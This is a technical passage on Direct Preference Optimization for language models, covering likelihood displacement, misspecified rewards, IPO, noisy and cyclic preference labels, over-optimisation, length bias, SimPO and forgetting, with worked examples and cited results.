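A modest fall in the preferred response's log-probability is usually harmless on open-ended tasks. A request for a recipe has many good answers, and the preferred response in the dataset is only one of them. If that response has 300 tokens, a fall of 4 in its log-probability lowers the probability of each token by about 1.3% on average. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's good results on general benchmarks that displacement is often benign, and Li and colleagues regard it as routine on its own. Lambert is more cautious, and considers its practical impact not well known.

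A drop in the preferred response's probability is more dangerous when few answers are acceptable. If a problem has one correct result, the probability lost by a correct solution is likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several findings that DPO tends to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning. Training on refusals is also risky when most pairs contain two of them, as is training on any pairs whose responses differ only in a minor detail.

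Practitioners can look for such pairs before training by computing length-normalised CHES scores and reading the highest-scoring examples. During training, the separate log-probability curves recommended earlier show whether displacement is happening. To find out whether it is harmful, practitioners can sample responses to held-out prompts from both the policy and the reference model, and measure the behaviour training was meant to produce, for example by the refusal rate or the share of correct answers. General win rates can miss a failure confined to one kind of prompt.

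Scoring a small probe set during training helps show where the lost probability went. The set needs a few hundred prompts, each with the preferred response, some paraphrases of it, and some clearly wrong answers. If the paraphrases stay about as likely while the preferred response becomes less likely, the model has probably just changed its wording. If the wrong answers become more likely relative to all the acceptable ones, the run needs investigating even if its samples still look normal. It also helps to record the most likely token at each position and its probability, because a rapid rise in that probability suggests squeezing.

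For per-token losses, another useful check is to compare the final hidden states of the policy and the starting model on a fixed set of responses. Averaging the differences and multiplying the average by the output vectors shows which tokens the shared shift favours. In seven of nine models that Li and colleagues tracked closely, the token that later took over was among the top eight beforehand, in one case 1,200 steps ahead. They examined completed runs, so nobody yet knows how many false alarms the check would raise during training.

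If the sampled behaviour has worsened, the easiest fixes to try are returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. The next is removing pairs of near-identical responses, followed by adding an SFT term to the loss if the preferred responses are good enough to imitate.

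## When the data or the model break DPO's assumptions

DPO can minimise its loss exactly and still produce a poor policy. This can happen even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser if the policy can't express the true reward, if some pairs always get the same label, or if no reward function matches the labels.

### A policy that can't express the true reward

A real network can't produce every distribution over responses, so it can express only some implicit rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyzes what DPO does when the network can't express the true reward.

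Over many labels, the average loss on a pair is the KL divergence between the labellers' preference probability and the policy's prediction, plus a constant that training can't change. Minimising the DPO loss therefore means solving

$$\min_\theta \sum_{y,\,y'} n_{y,y'}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(y \succ y')\,\|\,p_\theta(y \succ y')\big)$$

where $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times labellers compared the two responses. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection. DPO finds the expressible reward closest to the true one, and the most frequently compared pairs count most towards closeness. If the policy can express the true reward, every term can be zero at once and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO fits the common pairs at the expense of the rare ones.

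Their example has one prompt and three responses, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta \propto \big(e^{\theta},\ e^{-\theta},\ 1\big)$$

The reference model has $\theta = 0$ and gives each response a probability of one third. The implicit reward of response 1 minus that of response 3 is $\beta\theta$, and the implicit reward of response 2 minus that of response 3 is $-\beta\theta$. Both differences should be positive, but no value of $\theta$ can make both positive.

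Suppose $\beta = 10$ and labellers compare only responses 1 and 3. Their true reward gap is 1, so DPO sets $10\,\theta = 1$, which gives $\theta = 0.1$. The probability of response 2, the best one, falls from 0.333 to 0.301, and the expected reward falls from 2.000 to 1.968.

Maximizing the RLHF objective with the true rewards moves $\theta$ in the opposite direction. Near $\theta = 0$, the expected reward is about $2 - \theta/3$ and the KL divergence is about $\theta^2/3$. The objective is then about $2 - \theta/3 - 10\,\theta^2/3$, which peaks at $\theta = -0.05$, where the expected reward is about 2.017.

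The next table gives DPO's solution for other mixes of comparisons, all with unlimited labels. The last column is the expected reward minus 10 times the KL divergence.

| Pairs compared | $\theta$ | Expected reward | Regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Only 1 and 3 | 0.100 | 1.968 | 1.935 |
| 98% 1 and 3, 1% each of the others | 0.091 | 1.971 | 1.944 |
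| All three equally often | −0.043 | 2.014 | 2.008 |
| Only 1 and 2 | −0.050 | 2.017 | 2.009 |
| Only 2 and 3 | −0.200 | 2.073 | 1.941 |

If comparisons of 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the data and the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction. Comparing only 2 and 3 raises the reward, but moves the policy so far that the objective ends up below its starting value. Collecting more labels in the same proportions does not change these results.

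Gopalan and colleagues note that RLHF would raise the expected reward for any policy class if the reward model is accurate. That condition fails when labellers compare only responses 1 and 3, because the labels then contain no information about response 2. If the reward model happened to score response 2 halfway between the other two, RLHF would reach $\theta \approx 0.025$, which is also the wrong direction. RLHF does have an advantage in the 98% case. With enough labels, a reward model that scores each response separately learns all three gaps, however rare some comparisons are, and reinforcement learning then finds the right $\theta$.

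The reward model can also be the weaker of the two networks. Shi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is too limited, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the reward model is too limited. They tested this with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and online DPO. RLHF did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward function. DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model.

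Shi and colleagues expect the policy network to limit performance more often than the reward model does. A reward model only has to score finished text, while a DPO policy must also capture, at every token, how good the rest of the response is likely to be.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to each response's implicit reward during training. These numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. Without a constraint, they could absorb the whole reward and leave the policy untouched, so AuxDPO requires that

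$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) = 0$$

This restricts $\delta$ to changes in reward that wouldn't affect the best small step for RLHF. In the example, the three gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so the constraint becomes $\delta_1 = \delta_2$. The adjustments then cancel in the comparison between responses 1 and 2, so the true gap of −1 between them requires $20\,\theta = -1$, or $\theta = -0.05$. Setting $\delta_1 - \delta_3 = 1.5$ makes the other two gaps correct as well.

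This works for any mix of comparisons that includes all three pairs, as the proof assumes. If labellers compare only 1 and 3, every value of $\theta$ fits the labels perfectly with a suitable $\delta$, so AuxDPO can't identify the right one.

On a real dataset, AuxDPO trains two extra numbers per preference pair and turns the constraint into a penalty:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta_w - \delta_l\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\Big\lVert \text{mean of } \delta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \Big\rVert^2$$

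The researchers tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B either on UltraFeedback, which covers general requests, or on pairs made from MMLU-Pro questions, and held out a fifth of the questions for evaluation. IPO, explained below, is a variant of DPO.

| Training data | Before | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
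| MMLU-Pro pairs | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered accuracy in several subjects, including law and history, while training with AuxDPO raised it. The researchers also measured how often three models gave the correct or preferred answer a higher probability than the other one. On this measure, AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. The researchers didn't compare AuxDPO with RLHF or ask anyone to judge open-ended responses.

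It is also unclear whether AuxDPO works for the reason its theory gives. In full fine-tuning, each gradient has billions of entries and the dataset has far fewer responses, so the gradients are probably linearly independent. If they are, only $\delta = 0$ satisfies the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. For large models, AuxDPO enforces the constraint loosely within each batch and keeps $\delta$ from shrinking to zero. The gains therefore show that the extra variables help, but not that they help by correcting the projection.

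The theory is better justified when few parameters are trainable, because nonzero solutions then exist. AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO in experiments that trained only the last block or small LoRA adapters within it. A developer using LoRA therefore has more reason to try AuxDPO than one training every weight.

### Pairs that always get the same label

Suppose every labeller prefers response A to response B. Under Bradley–Terry, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap. The DPO loss on this pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$, which keeps falling as the margin $u$ grows, so it has no minimum.

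When all labellers prefer A, the gap $r(A)-r(B)$ is infinite, and the KL penalty has no effect however large $\beta$ is, because the closed form multiplies B's reference probability, relative to A's, by $e^{-(r(A)-r(B))/\beta} = 0$. If 99% of labellers prefer A, the gap is 4.6 and the penalty works normally. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, A's optimal probability is then 0.99 at $\beta = 1$ but only 0.61 at $\beta = 10$.

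In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out that small samples can make ordinary preferences look certain. If 80% of people prefer A, three labellers will all choose A about half the time. Many datasets have only one label per pair, which makes every pair look certain.

The effect appeared in a test with 1,000 possible responses, all equally good, and 1,000 random comparisons. Training started from the uniform policy, which was already the best one, but DPO moved most of the probability to a few responses that had happened to win and lowered the probability of many that had happened to lose to about $e^{-57}$. Raising $\beta$ made little difference.

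Language models rarely reach this extreme, because training usually stops after one epoch and the policy uses the same weights for every pair, so it can't fit each one separately. But then early stopping limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, which the KL penalty is supposed to do.

RLHF has the same problem in theory, since a reward model that fits these labels perfectly also needs infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is smaller in practice because developers regularise the reward model and it underfits. Its rewards stay finite, so $\beta$ can limit the policy's drift. Early stopping similarly protects DPO by keeping its implicit reward finite.

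### IPO: aiming for a fixed margin

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, changes the quantity that the policy maximises. They start from a general objective (the paper writes $\tau$ for $\beta$):

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\ y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. Choosing the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, gives the RLHF objective when Bradley–Terry holds. The log-odds rise steeply near certainty, increasing by 2.3 from 99% to 99.9% but only 0.4 from 50% to 60%.

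IPO uses $\Psi(q) = q$ instead. A response's reward is then $g(y)$, its average chance of beating a response drawn from $\mu$, which can't exceed 1. The closed form from the derivation of DPO still applies, with $g$ as the reward. Write $h_\pi$ for the difference between the log-ratios of two responses. For the optimal policy,

$$h_{\pi^*}(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} = \frac{g(y)-g(y')}{\beta}$$

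A policy could learn this by minimising the squared difference between the two sides, but nobody knows $g$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that a single label can replace $g(y)-g(y')$ without changing the best policy, if both responses are independent draws from $\mu$. The label is 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost. Each preference pair contributes once in each order, and since $h(y_l,y_w) = -h(y_w,y_l)$, the average is

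$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2 + h^2\Big] = \Big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

where $h = h_\pi(y_w,y_l)$. The last term is a constant, which leaves the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

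Since the DPO margin is $\beta h$, IPO's target margin is 0.5 on every pair. If two responses start out equally likely and A is always preferred, IPO gives A a final probability of $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 0.993 at $\beta = 0.1$, 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.51 at $\beta = 10$. DPO would push it to 1 in all three cases.

IPO has weaknesses of its own:

- A squared loss penalises overshooting, so training lowers the margin of an obviously better response if it exceeds 0.5.
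- *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that zero IPO loss can leave a pair ranked the wrong way round. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −42 and the other −34. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO closes 5 of the 8 points, and the policy still gives the worse response about 20 times the probability of the better one.
- *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses, so it doesn't rule out likelihood displacement.
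- The proof requires both responses to come independently from the same distribution. Datasets in which one model writes every preferred response and another writes every dispreferred one violate this.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small artificial problems. In the language-model experiments of Gopalan and colleagues, IPO beat DPO on the MMLU-Pro questions in the table above but lost some of the other comparisons. If margins keep growing, IPO is reasonable to try after first trying fewer training steps or a lower learning rate.

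### Noisy labels

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped at random, preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose 90% of labellers prefer response A to response B, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, A wins only 74% of the time, and the fitted gap shrinks to about 1.0. The damage is moderate because A still ranks first.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe several methods for noisy data. PerpCorrect trains a separate model to find wrong labels and corrects them in the dataset. Another method, rDPO, changes the loss instead. Writing $\ell(u) = -\log\sigma(u)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair, its corrected loss is

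$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. The correction needs an estimate of $\varepsilon$, and it worsens the problem with pairs that have only one label. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a margin of 10, the corrected loss is about −1.25, and it keeps falling as the margin grows.

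Label smoothing instead adds the two terms, giving $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-u)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2, so even pairs with unanimous labels have a finite target.

Label flips that depend on some feature of the response do more harm than random ones. If labellers often mistake long answers for good ones, the errors don't average out, and DPO trains the model to write longer answers. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes keeping full weight on labels that agree with the model and correcting only those that contradict it. In simulations with both random and feature-related flips, this method recovered the true preferences more accurately than rDPO and several other corrections. The simulations used clean validation labels for tuning, which a developer may not have. If the model already has a mistaken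 preference, the method may also discount the labels that could correct it.

RLHF offers no special protection, since its reward model fits the same labels with the same kind of loss.

Even random label flips can produce preferences that no reward can fit exactly. Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 1 and B's exceeds C's by 1. After 20% of labels are flipped, the fitted gap for each of those pairs is 0.57, which implies a gap of 1.14 between A and C, but fitting A and C directly gives 0.99.

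### Preferences that no reward fits

Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No reward function can reproduce these preferences, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A.

Such a cycle can arise even when every labeller is consistent. If a third of them rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then each response beats the next one in the cycle two thirds of the time. Preferences can also violate Bradley–Terry without a cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, and any other rate violates the model.

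When labellers compare all three pairs of the 70% cycle equally often, the best-fitting rewards are equal for all three responses. DPO therefore leaves the policy at the reference model, with a loss of 0.693 per pair, although a model that predicted each pair separately could reach 0.611. This is an acceptable result if the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, because no response beats that even mixture more than half the time, whereas C would beat a policy that always answers with A 70% of the time.

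Uneven comparisons cause more trouble. If labellers compare A and B far more often than the other pairs, the fitted reward is highest for A, lowest for B and halfway between for C. DPO then favours A over C, although labellers prefer C to A. As in the example with a limited policy, the result depends on which pairs the developer collected, but here a larger model wouldn't help.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how much such preferences cost. Let $f^*(y,y')$ be the log-odds that labellers prefer $y$ to $y'$. If a reward function explains the preferences, $f^*(y,y')$ is a difference between two rewards, and the log-odds around any three responses add up to zero. The researchers call the sum the curl:

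$$\mathrm{curl} = f^*(y_1,y_2) + f^*(y_2,y_3) + f^*(y_3,y_1)$$

Their overall measure, the triangle-curl $\mathcal{I}$, is the average of the squared curl over three responses drawn independently for the same prompt. It is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds. They compare DPO's lowest achievable loss with the loss of an ideal predictor that treats every pair separately, and prove that

$$\text{excess loss} \;\le\; \tfrac18\,(\text{error from limited model capacity}) + \tfrac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}$$

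A larger network can shrink the capacity term towards zero but can't change $\mathcal{I}$. If all preference probabilities and all the model's predictions lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess loss is also at least $\delta^2\mathcal{I}/6$.

In the 70% cycle, each preference has log-odds of 0.847, so the curl is 2.54 in one direction and −2.54 in the other. If the three responses are equally likely, three independent draws are all different 2/9 of the time, and the curl is zero otherwise. This gives $\mathcal{I} = 1.44$. The lower bound on the excess loss is about 0.02 and the upper bound is 0.060. The true value, averaged over independently drawn pairs, is 0.055, close to the upper bound.

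Wills and colleagues also give a much looser bound for finite datasets, which adds terms for estimation error. With 100,000 pairs, 95% confidence and rewards bounded between −5 and 5, one of those terms is already 0.086, more than the entire loss caused by the cycle. The theory shows which errors more data or a larger model can reduce, but developers can't use it to work out how many pairs to collect.

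A low excess loss guarantees that the policy has usually raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference model, but not that it generates better text. The analysis also excludes pairs with unanimous preferences, whose log-odds are infinite.

They leave estimating $\mathcal{I}$ from real data to future work, but a developer can run a rough check by collecting sets of three responses to the same prompt and having independent labellers compare each pair once. Under Bradley–Terry, the three labels form a cycle at most 25% of the time, whatever the rewards are. In the 70% example, they would form a cycle 37% of the time. A rate clearly above 25% rules out Bradley–Terry, but a lower rate doesn't confirm it.

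RLHF has the same problem with cyclic preferences if its reward model gives each response a single score. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that exact DPO and exact RLHF have the same optimal policy even when the Bradley–Terry model is false, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite and the policy can take any distribution. Switching to PPO therefore doesn't help with cycles.

Avoiding the problem requires an objective based on preferences between pairs instead of individual scores, such as IPO's, which maximises the chance of beating responses from a fixed distribution. If IPO instead uses fresh responses from the current policy, training becomes a search for a Nash equilibrium. Ignoring the KL penalty, this is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) describes this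 equivalence. However, generating and labelling new responses throughout training gives up much of the simplicity that makes DPO attractive.

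## Over-optimisation, longer answers and forgetting

A DPO run can make the model worse even while the loss, the margin and the accuracy on held-out pairs all improve. Judges may prefer the model's responses from a few hundred steps earlier, its responses may grow much longer without getting better, or it may lose an ability.

### Over-optimisation

Researchers first measured over-optimisation in RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained a second reward model on its labels. When they optimised against the second model, the gold score followed a predictable curve.

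DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained each model size with seven values of $\beta$, using 92,000 preference pairs for one epoch each time. They repeated this with IPO and SLiC, a related method that uses a hinge loss. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

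For all three losses, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the reference model, then fell as the KL divergence grew further. Runs with a small $\beta$ did best after about a quarter of the data and got worse for the rest of the epoch. With a batch size of 128, a quarter of the data is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150 of them.

The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest at a given $\beta$ and started to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

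The researchers fitted the win rates with the curve from the RLHF work, here with $a$ and $b$ as the fitted constants:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence but about the same as that of a quadratic in $d$, so the data are better evidence for a peak than for this formula.

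Neither the DPO loss nor the reward accuracy predicted which checkpoints would have the highest win rates. He, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Ultra-DPO* on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences between chatbot replies. Accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising after the win rate had begun to fall. In a comparison run with reinforcement learning, the reward score and the win rate rose together throughout, but that run may have stopped before its win rate peaked. At low KL divergence, DPO had the higher win rate.

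### How it happens without a reward model

In RLHF, the policy generates new text, and the reward model sometimes scores it too highly. DPO never scores new text during training, but its policy is always the exact optimum for its implicit reward, so any response whose implicit reward is too high also becomes too likely.

The preference data give very little information about most responses. In an example adapted from Rafailov and colleagues, a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. This is true of a policy that gives A and B a probability of 0.49 each and C 0.02, and also of one that gives A and B 0.01 each and C 0.98. The loss is 0.693 for both policies, although their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.32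 and 0.99. An explicit KL penalty would favour the first policy.

In a real dataset, labellers have judged almost none of the possible responses, so the loss can have many minima, some of which put a lot of probability on text no labeller has seen. The researchers also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference pair. With all three losses, the network put a substantial share of its probability on sequences outside the data, whether $\beta$ was 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

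Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why $\beta$ doesn't prevent this. For a small margin $u$, the DPO loss is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(u) \approx 0.693 - \frac{u}{2} + \frac{u^2}{8}$$

The linear term increases the margin and the squared term limits the increase. If the current policy generated the responses, the squared term has the same effect on the weights, on average, as a KL penalty. With a fixed dataset, this holds only while the policy is close to the reference model. Further away, the squared term constrains the policy only on text similar to the dataset, and can shift probability towards other text.

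Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by the policy-to-reference probability ratios of both responses, capped to prevent extreme values. This lets old pairs stand in for fresh samples from the policy. They report less over-optimisation, especially at low $\beta$. However, the theory assumes that the reference model generated both responses, which is rarely true of downloaded data. The method also gives almost no weight to pairs in which both responses have become less likely. For example, log-ratios of −4 and −8 give a weight of $e^{-12}$, or about 0.000006.

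### Why answers get longer

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so small changes add up to more in a long response. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02. The log-ratio is then 6 for a response of 300 tokens and 2 for one of 100. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.6 and 0.2, even though every token gained the same amount. If labellers usually preferred the longer response, this change lowers the loss. It also raises the ratio of the long response's probability to the short one's to $e^{4}$, or about 55, times its value under the reference model.

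In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO can amplify a slight bias towards longer responses in its training data. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens in HH-RLHF, against 75.7 for dispreferred ones, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. After DPO on either dataset, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote answers about twice as long on average, and a smaller $\beta$ made them longer still. The implicit reward had little correlation with length on the dataset's responses, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on responses that the trained policy wrote. Checking the training pairs would therefore have missed the problem.

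Their fix, often called R-DPO, subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the RLHF objective, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The derivation then goes through as before and gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\Big]$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$ and the preferred response is 200 tokens longer. The length terms add 2 inside the logistic function, so the gradient weight starts at 0.12 instead of 0.5. If the preferred response is 200 tokens shorter, the weight starts at 0.88. Pairs in which the shorter response was preferred therefore influence training most. The loss also no longer starts at 0.693, so checking for that value doesn't work here.

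Models trained with regularisation and a small $\beta$ gave answers as short as those from ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.5$, but beat its win rate by close to 20% in dialogue and 15% in summarisation. In a longer dialogue experiment, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The regularised model kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long.

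Length exploitation can't fully explain why DPO peaks early. Park and colleagues conclude that it causes the early peak, but Rafailov and colleagues applied Park's fix to the summarisation task and still saw over-optimisation.

Later fixes for length have had uneven results. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports answers 10–40% shorter and better performance. *BA-DPO* (2026) compared several methods on human preference data and found that R-DPO removed 77–89% of the length DPO had added, but overcorrected, so the resulting policy favoured shorter responses. SamPO, another fix, produced longer answers than plain DPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the judge's scores ranked the methods in order of answer length, so it was impossible to tell whether the shorter answers were really worse.

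### Length-controlled win rates

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily answer length can change a win rate. AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible.

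A length-controlled win rate estimates what the judge would have chosen if both models' answers had been equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, here in simplified notation:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{s}\right) + \psi\,d_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ measures the model's strength against the baseline, $\Delta\text{length}$ is the length difference between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. After fitting, the method sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions.

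For example, with $\theta = -0.4$, $\phi = 1$ and no difficulty term, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a predicted win rate of 59%, because the length term adds 0.76. Without the length term, the predicted win rate is 40%.

With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation with rankings from human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the evidence for that improvement is only suggestive ($p = 0.07$).

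The correction has limits. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that changing only the length a model was told to write moved its length-controlled score between 23% and 29%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from each model. If a DPO model always writes longer answers than the baseline, the score depends on extrapolation. Some answers are also better because they are longer, for instance when they include a necessary step. Comparisons should therefore report the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average answer length.

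### SimPO

SimPO changes the reward itself. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, noticed that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the policy still gave the preferred response a lower average log-probability per token. They made that average the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

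Unlike length-normalised DPO, this loss has no reference model and includes a target margin, $\gamma$. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.8 for the preferred response and −1.0 for the rejected one. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.4 - 1 = -0.6$ and the loss is 1.04. The policy already ranks the pair correctly, but training still pushes strongly to widen the gap until it is well above 0.2 per token.

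The researchers trained four models on UltraFeedback prompts and tuned each method separately. The table shows length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, win rate on Arena-Hard (difficult technical requests), and accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO / SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO / SimPO | GSM8K, before / DPO / SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT only | 15.1 / 21.5 | 10.4 / 16.6 | 28.1 / 21.8 / 22.2 |
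| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 / 32.1 | 16.3 / 21.0 | 40.5 / 40.3 / 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT only | 18.2 / 22.0 | 15.9 / 23.4 | 46.3 / 38.7 / 31.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 / 44.7 | 32.6 / 33.8 | 68.7 / 49.8 / 50.7 |

SimPO depended on dividing the reward by answer length. Without this, the first model's AlpacaEval score fell from 21.5 to 11.9, and its output became long and repetitive. Even with it, SimPO's answers were sometimes longer than DPO's, by up to 26% on AlpacaEval 2.

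SimPO took about 20% less time and 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation, but DPO can get much of the same saving by precomputing the reference log-probabilities. SimPO also removes the only term that ties the policy to its starting point, and adds another setting to tune, $\gamma$. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with careful tuning, but acknowledge that the loss allows it, and later experiments by Li and colleagues on vocabulary collapse produced incoherent SimPO models. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding length normalisation to a weighted DPO loss reduced scores on two chat benchmarks. A developer who mainly wants shorter answers can first try R-DPO or length-normalised DPO, which both keep the reference model.

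### Forgetting

The GSM8K column shows that DPO also lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's mathematics score, from 68.7% to 49.8%. The model's average over six benchmarks fell only from 66.9 to 65.9, because other scores rose. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as the drop in a benchmark average from the reference model to the trained one. By that definition, this model's forgetting was about one point. Meng and colleagues suggest that the training data, the settings or a mismatched chat template in the evaluation may explain part of the mathematics drop.

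DPO still seems to cause less forgetting than SFT. *CapTrack* (2026) compared the two with the same amount of data, mix of subjects and hyperparameters, and DPO caused substantially less forgetting. *Thomson* (2026) likewise found that SFT quickly damaged general abilities in its setting, even with general data mixed in, and so used two stages of DPO before reinforcement learning.

A later training stage may erase what the model learned in an earlier one. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, June 2026) tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on two preference objectives in turn, in both orders, on four datasets. Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs in which training raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, compared with the original model, so 50% means no net change.

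| Dataset | First objective, then second | Accuracy on first objective after stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
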